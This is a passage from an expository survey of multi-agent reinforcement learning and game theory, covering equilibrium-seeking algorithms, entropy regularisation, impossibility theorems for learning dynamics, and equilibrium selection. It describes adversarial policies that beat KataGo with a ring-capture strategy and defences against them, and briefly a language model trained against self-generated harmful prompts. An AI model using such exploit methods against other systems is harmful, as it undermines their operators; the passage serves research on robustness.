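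The experiments tested seven algorithms on each of five games. Each algorithm had three runs per game at each of 50 random settings, then ten more at each of the best five settings. This made 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

| Algorithm | Basis | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, phasic policy gradient, magnetic mirror descent | Generic policy gradients | Lowest overall, and roughly equal |
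| Regularised Nash dynamics | DeepNash's algorithm | Sometimes close, usually worse |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Best responses to average past play | Sometimes close, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly poor, but found an equilibrium of Dark Hex in some runs |
| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Uncompetitive in every game |

Matches between the trained networks gave a similar ranking. PSRO occasionally succeeded, but only in the one game where the first player can always win without randomising.

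Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. Four of the games are closely related. Apart from ESCHER, the researchers tested only the original versions of the game-theoretic methods, which have dozens of later variants. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. Stopping there may especially disadvantage PSRO, which has to train new networks in every round. The generic methods also had an advantage because their search began from a setting that had already worked in such games, while the other algorithms mostly started from their software's defaults.

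The comparison covers only methods that train neural networks from sampled play. When a developer can go through the whole game, counterfactual regret minimisation still produces strategies that are much harder to exploit. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, one variant reached an exploitability of about 0.0004 after 512 rounds. In a check of their software, Rudolph and colleagues' networks trained with magnetic mirror descent lost about 0.14 per game to an opponent trained to beat them. If there are no draws, that means losing 57 games out of 100.

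### What the entropy bonus does

The generic methods need one unusual setting to work this well. Magnetic mirror descent shows its role most clearly. If $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$, each update chooses

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

The last term keeps the new policy near the current one. The middle term pulls the new policy towards a reference policy $\rho$. If $\rho$ gives every action the same probability, the middle term acts as an *entropy bonus*, a reward for being unpredictable. PPO normally includes such a bonus too.

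In matching pennies, the bonus works like the small private costs that made plain gradient training converge in the $xy$ game. A coefficient of 0.1 allows step sizes up to about 0.198, but a coefficient of 0.01 allows only about 0.02. Rudolph and colleagues got the best results with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01, which may explain why PPO did so badly in earlier studies.

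The entropy bonus also changes the strategies that training produces. In the one-bet poker game, an entropy coefficient of 0.1 raises player 1's bluffing rate from a third to about 37% and player 2's calling rate from two thirds to about 68%. A perfect opponent who alternated between the two seats could win about 0.013 per hand against these strategies.

So training still involves a solution concept, though nobody has to name it. The players approach an equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each is also rewarded for being unpredictable. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that, for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, at least one of the policies their method produces during self-play comes close to such a regularised equilibrium.

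Rudolph and colleagues also used exploitability to choose the best settings, so their experiment shows that a generic algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium when somebody measures the distance to one. A developer who can't calculate exploitability has to tune the bonus some other way. Zhang and Stella (2026) point out in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* that this is especially hard when the payoffs are unknown or keep changing. They propose a rule without regularisation, which shifts probability towards actions that currently do better than average. In rock-paper-scissors with changing payoffs, this rule stayed closer to the equilibrium than a regularised rule, which swung widely.

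This partly supports the objection. The training algorithm can be generic, at least in these games, but the target is still minimax play against a single opponent with exactly opposed interests.

### Self-play with language models

Language models are the natural test of the argument from scale, because developers already train them with general-purpose reinforcement learning. In 2025 Bo Liu and colleagues introduced SPIRAL, in which a language model plays zero-sum games against continually updated copies of itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Its results improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, more than they did when it was trained on 25,000 games by expert players.

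SPIRAL used ordinary policy gradients with one adjustment for having two players. The expected reward can differ between the two seats in a game, so it keeps a separate average reward for each seat and rewards the model for beating that average. But its main results are about reasoning, and a better mathematics score doesn't show how much a determined opponent could win from the model at poker.

In another 2025 project, Mickel Liu and colleagues trained a language model specifically to resist prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The model alternately wrote such prompts and tried to answer them safely, while a second model judged the results. Models trained this way resisted attacks on safety tests better than models trained against a fixed attacker. The researchers justified the design by arguing that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the model answers every possible attack safely.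 They didn't show that training reaches one, so the test results are evidence only about the attacks tested.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) combines PPO with varied opponents. Its agent uses a transformer to read earlier poker hands and trains against a league of its own strongest versions. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, it won a lot from deliberately flawed opponents and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies.

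However, not losing on average to an equilibrium strategy is a weak test of safety, because an agent's weaknesses show up only against an opponent that looks for them. In matching pennies, even a player who always shows heads passes this test.

### Simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

Go suits general-purpose training better than most games do. It has two players, no hidden information and exactly opposed interests, and programs trained by self-play have been stronger than any human for years. These programs also search ahead before each move, which gives them an advantage over programs that rely on gradient training alone.

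In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's parameters.

The attacker was trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

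The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

More search makes the attack less reliable but doesn't stop it. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

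### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then almost never won. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against this defence and two of their own, and found a successful attack on all three.

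| Network attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 network, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network from nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Network with a different architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

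These win rates depend heavily on how many positions KataGo searches. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in that network. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

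In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker to beat the latest KataGo network and training a new network to beat that attacker. The final network beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final network's computation, still won 81% of games when that network searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

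They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional architecture isn't the cause.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. Two copies of a network misjudge rings in the same way, so neither is likely to exploit the other's mistake, and the training games rarely reveal it. They suggest PSRO or DeepNash's method as possible remedies but didn't test either. The attacks show that self-play can leave serious gaps, but not that an algorithm designed around an equilibrium would close them.

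More training of the same kind might also help. The defences worked well against any fixed attack, and in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A way to generate varied attacks with less computation could therefore help the defender.

The newest network in these tests is from May 2024. The KataGo project released a larger, very strong network in April 2026, and the published attacks don't show whether it has the same weakness. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. This is ordinary good play, so the match provides little evidence about the ring attack.

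Similar gaps appear outside Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studied programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against opponents trained to exploit them. The study trained only one such opponent per program, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a tournament between the programs would not have revealed the difference. Mazumdar, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise distinguishes beating the best human from consistently beating every player.

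### Partly shared interests

Even an agent that nobody can exploit may do badly when interests partly agree. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents using the entropy coefficient of 0.1 that works well in zero-sum games each cooperate less than once in 20,000 rounds. Both average about 1, instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that one simple policy gradient method might serve as a universal algorithm for games, citing their own results in zero-sum games and PPO's good results in cooperative ones. Neither kind of game tests what happens when agents could gain by cooperating but are tempted to defect.

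Agents with identical rewards can also fail with an unfamiliar partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a policy for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals for a shared score. The policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The partner could not simply sabotage the game, because the method requires its behaviour to make sense with at least one possible teammate. It could still follow a convention incompatible with the policy's own.

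Some evidence of this problem exists in language models. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a repeated game in which each could contribute to a common fund or keep its money. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary language models cooperated consistently. The models tested are now old, and they differed in more than their reasoning training, so the result is only a reason not to assume that better reasoning brings cooperation.

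Making the network larger does not necessarily help either. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength rose steadily with network size in Connect Four and Pentago. In a third board game, Oware, this trend did not hold for the largest networks. That was a training failure, since a large network can represent every strategy a smaller one can.

When agents' interests partly align, a larger network can do worse even if training works perfectly. In Shoham and colleagues' game, a Row network so simple that it can only play up ends up with a payoff of 3. A larger network that can also play down learns to play down, Column adapts, and Row's payoff ends up at 2. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) shows that this can happen more generally, and cites experiments in which users were worse off when all competing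 firms adopted larger models.

The sceptic's best answer is still to train agents against varied opponents. But Weis and colleagues' agents defected when trained without such opponents, and choosing an agent's training opponents is a way of choosing an agent model.

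## The objection that equilibria are the wrong target

Critics of game theory may agree that agents with conflicting goals need some target but deny that it should be an equilibrium. Some of their arguments apply only to Nash equilibrium, others to any solution concept.

### Learning without knowing what others want

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if each agent's updates depend on all agents' current strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Plain gradient play is uncoupled. Agents with separate owners usually need such a rule, because they don't know what the other owners want.

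*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth uncoupled rule converges stably to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. One of its proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 for differing from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

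Suppose player 3 now earns 1.1 instead of 1 for showing heads when player 1 shows tails. Player 3 is then indifferent only if player 1 shows heads 52.4% of the time, so player 1 does that in the new equilibrium, while players 2 and 3 still show heads 50% of the time. A rule that converges in the new game must leave player 1 at 52.4% once the others are at 50%. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at 52.4% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%.

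In the original game, then, nothing pulls any of the three players back to one half when the other two are already there. The diagonal entries of the derivative matrix are therefore all zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, as stable convergence would require.

The proof doesn't assume that agents try to raise their payoffs, so more sophisticated updates of the same type would not help. It does assume that agents don't know each other's payoffs. Uncoupled rules can converge in two-player zero-sum and potential games, but there, knowing the type of game already gives an agent some information about the others' payoffs.

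Hart and Mas-Colell also note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in every finite game. They half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule. The impossibility result therefore counts against Nash equilibrium as a target for independent learners, but not against correlated equilibrium.

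### What memory changes

In Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, an agent carries only its strategy from one moment to the next. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) lets agents keep extra variables, such as a forecast of their payoffs. The optimistic gradient method, which stores one earlier gradient, is a simple case. The extra variables add entries to the diagonal of the derivative matrix, so its eigenvalues no longer have to add up to zero. Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan had previously used this kind of anticipation to learn the equilibrium of Jordan's game.

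Toonsi and Shamma prove that if a finite game has an isolated equilibrium where every agent uses all its actions, some uncoupled rule with memory converges to it. (They define "isolated" by a technical condition that almost all games meet.) The guarantee has three limits:

- The agents must start close to the equilibrium.
- No single rule works for every game. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of games in which any rule that is stable at the mixed equilibrium of one is unstable at that of the other.
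- Some equilibria require memory variables that would be unstable on their own. An agent with such a memory may fail to find a best response even after the other agents have stopped changing.

Randomness is another way around the 2003 theorem. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled agents can reach a pure Nash equilibrium, where one exists, if they experiment at random and remember the last two rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell describe such methods as search procedures, and a random search could take a very long time in a large game.

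### Equilibria that form a loop

Could agents do better if they knew everybody's payoffs? Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, show that full knowledge is not always enough. They use this game:

| | Column: left | Column: centre | Column: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row: bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

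Starting from top left, the players can take turns moving without lowering their own payoffs: Column moves to the right, Row to the middle, Column to the centre, Row to the bottom, Column to the left and Row back to the top. Every point on this route, including the mixtures between one cell and the next, is a Nash equilibrium. These points form a closed loop, and the game has no other equilibria.

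Milionis and colleagues require a learning rule to be continuous and deterministic, to stay still at every Nash equilibrium, and to have a measure of progress, as a single learner has in its loss. The measure must be continuous, fall whenever the agents are not at an equilibrium, and have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

In this game no rule can meet all three requirements. A rule that did would pull the whole strategy space into a thin band around the loop without tearing the space or moving any point of the loop. That is impossible because the strategy space has no hole. For the same reason, nobody can pull a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it if the rim stays in place.

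The theorem still allows agents to reach an equilibrium from every starting point, but only if the set of equilibria as a whole is unstable. Suppose every point inside a disc moves straight up and slows to a stop at the rim. Every starting point then ends on the rim, but a point just inside the bottom of the disc crosses to the top. In a game like this, a small disturbance at some equilibria would send the agents far away to a different one.

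Games with a continuous loop of equilibria are rare, because small changes in the payoffs usually break the loop. In almost all finite games the equilibria are separate points, and for these games Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. The drawback is that somebody has to find that equilibrium first. They also extend the impossibility result to a less exceptional set of games, but only for rules that stay still at every approximate equilibrium.

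Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, suspect that this drawback is unavoidable. One step of the straight-line rule reveals a line that contains an equilibrium, and they give a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a given line, so calculating even one step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that if some rule converges in every game, even if it takes exponentially many steps, and each step is quick to calculate, then all PPAD problems are easy. So far they have proved the weaker result that such a rule, if it also comes with an easily calculated measure of progress, would make PPAD equal to the smaller class CLS, which most researchers consider unlikely.

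*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, November 2026) extends the topological argument to local equilibria. It constructs a two-player zero-sum game with a quadratic payoff, in which each player has three parameters between 0 and 1. The game's first-order local equilibria form a loop with six edges, plus one separate point. No continuous deterministic learning rule can stay still at all of these equilibria and also move steadily towards the set from every starting point.

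The theorem covers projected gradient descent, extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, and step sizes that change over time. It holds even with unlimited computing power, so it is independent of the hardness results for the same target. Small changes to the payoff leave the obstacle in place, so the loop is not a rare coincidence. The theorem does not cover random or discontinuous rules, or rules that move along the loop or aim for one chosen point. STON'R, for example, only has to reach one solution from one corner.

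The table compares what these results assume.

| Learning rule | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and deterministic, no memory, own payoffs only | The game's only Nash equilibrium | No rule converges stably in every game |
| Smooth and deterministic, with memory, own payoffs only | An isolated Nash equilibrium that uses every action | Some rule converges from nearby, but no rule works for every game |
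| Random experiments, two rounds of memory, own payoffs only | A pure Nash equilibrium, if one exists | Some rules converge |
| Continuous and deterministic, any knowledge, still at every equilibrium | The whole set of Nash equilibria | Stable convergence is impossible in some games |
| Continuous and deterministic, any knowledge, with or without memory, still at every solution | The whole set of first-order local equilibria | Stable convergence is impossible in some quadratic zero-sum games |

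A designer who needs only one equilibrium of one known game can often avoid all these obstacles, but a universal rule for independent learners can't, at least when the target is Nash equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria fare better here too, because any mixture of two of them is another, so the set lacks the hole that the topological argument requires.

### Dynamics as the meaning of a game

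Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, argue that when learning agents don't settle at a Nash equilibrium, the defect is in the equilibrium concept rather than in learning. They want game theory to study the states that agents keep returning to.

A theorem that Charles Conley proved in the 1970s supports this approach. The theorem groups two states together if the agents can get from each to the other by following their learning rule, with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. It shows that the agents always end up in one of these groups. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018), Papadimitriou and Piliouras build a family of solution concepts on this result.

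The groups can be complicated, so researchers approximate them with a graph. An arrow runs from one outcome to another whenever a single agent would gain by switching from the first to the second. A *sink equilibrium* is a group of outcomes in which following the arrows can lead from any outcome to any other, but never out of the group. Every finite game has at least one, and an algorithm can find them all in little more time than it takes to read the payoffs.

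Rock-paper-scissors with costly ties shows the appeal of this idea. If Row plays rock and Column plays paper, Row gains by switching to scissors. Column then gains by switching to rock, Row by switching to paper, and so on, returning to the start after six switches. No profitable switch leads from any of these outcomes to a tie, so the six outcomes without a tie form the only sink equilibrium. Agents that cycle through them avoid the costly ties and so do better than they would at the Nash equilibrium, which also predicts their play poorly.

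The forecast depends on the learning rule. Much of the theory uses the *replicator dynamic*, in which the probability $x_s$ of action $s$ changes at the rate

$$\dot x_s = x_s\,\big(u(s) - \bar u\big)$$

where $u(s)$ is the action's current payoff and $\bar u$ is the agent's average. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, proved that a cycle like this one, in which every switch gains the same amount, attracts nearby agents under the replicator dynamic. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) extends the result to cycles with unequal gains.

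The graph is still only an approximation. Biggar and Papadimitriou found a two-player game that has two sink equilibria but only one *attractor*, a minimal set of states that draws in everything nearby. Their example rules out the one-to-one match between sink equilibria and attractors that researchers had hoped for.

*Preference graphs* (2025) points out that a game can also have several sink equilibria. It proposes starting from a probability distribution over the agents' initial strategies and calculating how often they end up in each sink. Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) do something similar in *α-Rank* to evaluate agents. In one example, two players prefer different meeting places but would rather meet than not. The simulated populations spend equal time at each meeting place and almost none apart.

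Such a calculation predicts what agents will do, but a designer also has to decide what they should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only sink equilibrium is mutual defection. In matching pennies, all four cells form a single cycle, so the sink equilibrium includes every outcome and a player can't use it to choose a strategy. A player can use the Nash equilibrium, because playing each action half the time guarantees an average payoff of 0 against any opponent. A poker developer needs that kind of guarantee, even if learning agents would circle the equilibrium forever.

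Long-run behaviour also depends on both the game and the learning rule. Naive learners and LOLA agents end up with very different payoffs in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the payoff matrix alone doesn't determine how agents will behave in the long run. This part of Papadimitriou and Piliouras's argument supports choosing an agent model before a solution concept. Their proposal weakens the case for using Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour, but not the case for solution concepts in general, because the sink equilibria they propose are themselves a solution concept.

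### Several equilibria and separate developers

Even agents that reliably reach equilibria may reach different ones. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column: stag | Column: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If Column hunts stag with probability $q$, the slope of Row's expected payoff with respect to its own probability of hunting stag is $4q - 3$, so Row moves towards stag only if $q$ is above three quarters. Suppose two developers each train an agent against a copy of itself, one starting with a 0.9 probability of hunting stag and the other with 0.5. The first agent learns to hunt stag and the second learns to hunt hare. Each developer has found a Nash equilibrium, but when the two agents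 play each other, the first gets 0.

Training the agents together doesn't guarantee the better equilibrium either. If they follow their own gradients in small steps, they reach it only when their starting probabilities of choosing stag add up to more than 1.5. If those probabilities are chosen uniformly at random, this happens one time in eight. Garrido-Merchán describes a similar bias in noisy independent learners, which tend to select the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose action earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. Here that action is hare, which earns 3 against such an opponent, while stag earns 2.

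Identical payoffs don't remove the difficulty. In the two-café example, a central planner can calculate that meeting is best, but neither friend can work out from this which café to visit. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a team as a single agent preserves the best achievable value but loses this information.

A developer who controls the whole learning process can choose the equilibrium. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the stacked gradients $\xi$ by a positive definite matrix that changes with the agents' parameters. Because $\xi$ is zero at every equilibrium, the matrix can't move any of them, but it can make an unwanted equilibrium repel the agents while the chosen one still attracts them.

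If ordinary gradient play is attracted to an unwanted equilibrium, the method can drive the agents away from it if and only if the symmetric part $S$ of the derivative matrix has a negative eigenvalue there. The method therefore fails at an equilibrium of a zero-sum game where each agent's loss curves upwards in its own parameters.

In a stag hunt with adjustable levels of commitment, ordinary gradient play reached the stag equilibrium from 36 of 81 starting points and the hare equilibrium from the other 45. With the matrix, all 81 led to stag. Mahesh and colleagues also studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an entropy bonus. This game had two attracting equilibria that were mirror images, in which one player earned 2.04 and the other 1.22. Ordinary gradient play reached each equilibrium in 60 of 120 runs. With the matrix, all 120 runs reached the chosen one.

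The method requires someone to know both equilibria in advance and choose which to favour. In the stag hunt, the matrix also had to mix the two hunters' gradients, because no adjustment that treated each hunter separately could move them away from the hare equilibrium. Developers with separate agents would have to agree on both the equilibrium and the matrix, and the player who earns 1.22 might well refuse.

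Mahesh and colleagues also prove that better optimisation can't replace that agreement. If two equilibria are mirror images and a deterministic learning rule treats the agents alike, either both equilibria attract the learners or neither does. This result covers plain gradient play and SGA with a fixed strength. Choosing between such equilibria takes a convention that treats the agents differently, such as which of two ships gives way.

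A convention can sometimes arise by chance. The two friends could each pick a café at random every day until they meet, and then keep going to that one. On average they would meet on the second day. But this works only if they learn together. Two programs from separate companies may have no shared history when they first meet, and a failed first meeting can be harmful.

### Disagreement over what is fair

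The cafés are equally good for both friends, but agreeing on an equilibrium is harder when each one favours somebody. Baumann (2022) warns in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that even agents that know all the payoffs may then fail to cooperate because they use different notions of fairness.

Suppose two programs, A and B, bargain over 10 hours of computing time. Each program gets 1 unit of value from every hour it can use, but B can use at most 5 hours. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Two well-known bargaining rules divide the hours differently.

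- The *Nash bargaining solution*, which is separate from Nash equilibrium, maximises the product of the gains. It gives each program 5 hours.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Program A could get 10 and B could get 5, so A receives 6⅔ hours and B receives 3⅓.

If A's developer trained it to insist on the second rule and B's developer trained it to insist on the first, the two programs demand 11⅔ hours in total and both get nothing. Either rule would have worked if both programs had used it. Both divisions are Nash equilibria of the game in which each program names a demand and neither gets anything if the demands total more than 10 hours. The equilibrium condition therefore can't determine which rule the programs should use.

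Baumann suggests that developers should aim for Pareto-efficient equilibria, since Nash equilibria can be bad for everybody. That would rule out the equilibrium in which both players hunt hare, but it wouldn't decide between the two divisions of computing time, because both are efficient. Agents may also hold different beliefs about their situation and have reasons to hide what they know. Baumann concludes that agents that learn well don't automatically bargain well, and that they need a way to handle conflicting ideas of fairness without giving in to exploitation or letting cooperation collapse.

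This objection applies to any solution concept that accepts more than one outcome. It is stronger against coarse correlated equilibrium than against Nash equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator could choose among the equilibria, but the owners would first have to agree on the mediator. Combining the objectives into one doesn't help either, since the owners would then argue about the weights. Separate developers need conventions, communication or tests with unfamiliar partners in addition to a solution concept.

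### Is game theory too narrow?

Shoham and colleagues' question about the purpose of multi-agent learning drew several replies in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007. In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) objected that they fit the whole field into game theory. His example is simulated robot soccer, where each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents and must make decisions ten times a second from incomplete information. Soccer is formally a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding any equilibrium of it with the methods of the time.

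In his own work on soccer, Stone instead asked which parts of the problem a program should learn. His players learned how and where to pass, without an explicit model of what their opponents would do. Shoham and colleagues had remarked that there is no reason to assume in advance that single-agent methods will carry over to several agents. Stone called this technically correct but somewhat misleading, because there is equally no reason to assume that these methods will fail, and they can be a useful first attempt.

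DeepNash's success at Stratego has since weakened the argument from size, because DeepNash was trained to approach an equilibrium of a very large game. OpenAI Five supports Stone's other point, because it succeeded with a general-purpose method and no explicit equilibrium target.

Another of Stone's examples is harder to answer. Economists often cite the US government's auctions of radio spectrum as a success for game theory. Stone points out that the designers had to simplify the problem, which repeatedly led to auction rules that bidders could exploit. A correlated equilibrium or a sink equilibrium of the simplified game would have had the same weakness, since every solution concept starts from a given set of strategies and payoffs.

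Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, accept the game-theoretic frame but agree that there has been a "rush to equilibrium". They think a learning rule should first be a plausible description of how somebody behaves, and that convergence to equilibrium should not be the main reason to study it. They add that, as Nash recognised, players in general games need some way to coordinate their expectations before they can play an equilibrium.

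Their reply adds that when the same two agents meet repeatedly, each has a reason to influence what the other learns. In a large population with random, anonymous meetings, an agent is unlikely to meet the same opponent again soon, so it gains almost nothing by teaching that opponent. A simple rule that responds to past play can then be close to optimal. Opponent shaping may therefore be worthwhile in a negotiation between two companies but not in a large anonymous market, even if the payoffs are the same.

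Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, defend a role for equilibria. Under the replicator dynamic, any state that is stable and draws in all nearby states is a Nash equilibrium. Such equilibria are natural places for a population to end up, and the size of the region of starting states that lead to each one indicates how likely the population is to reach it.

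They illustrate this with two kinds of market in which ten traders choose between two bidding strategies, one that imitates human bidding and one designed for software. If half the traders start with each strategy, all end up using the software strategy in a market that matches buyers and sellers at fixed times, but all end up bidding like humans in a market that matches them continuously. Equilibrium analysis helps a designer compare the two markets only when combined with a learning rule and a starting point.

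This analysis, like that of the auctions, depends on its simplifications. A trader with a third kind of strategy might overturn either result, as Tuyls and Parsons acknowledge. One way to check is to let new agents search for profitable strategies against the finished system rather than a model of it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.
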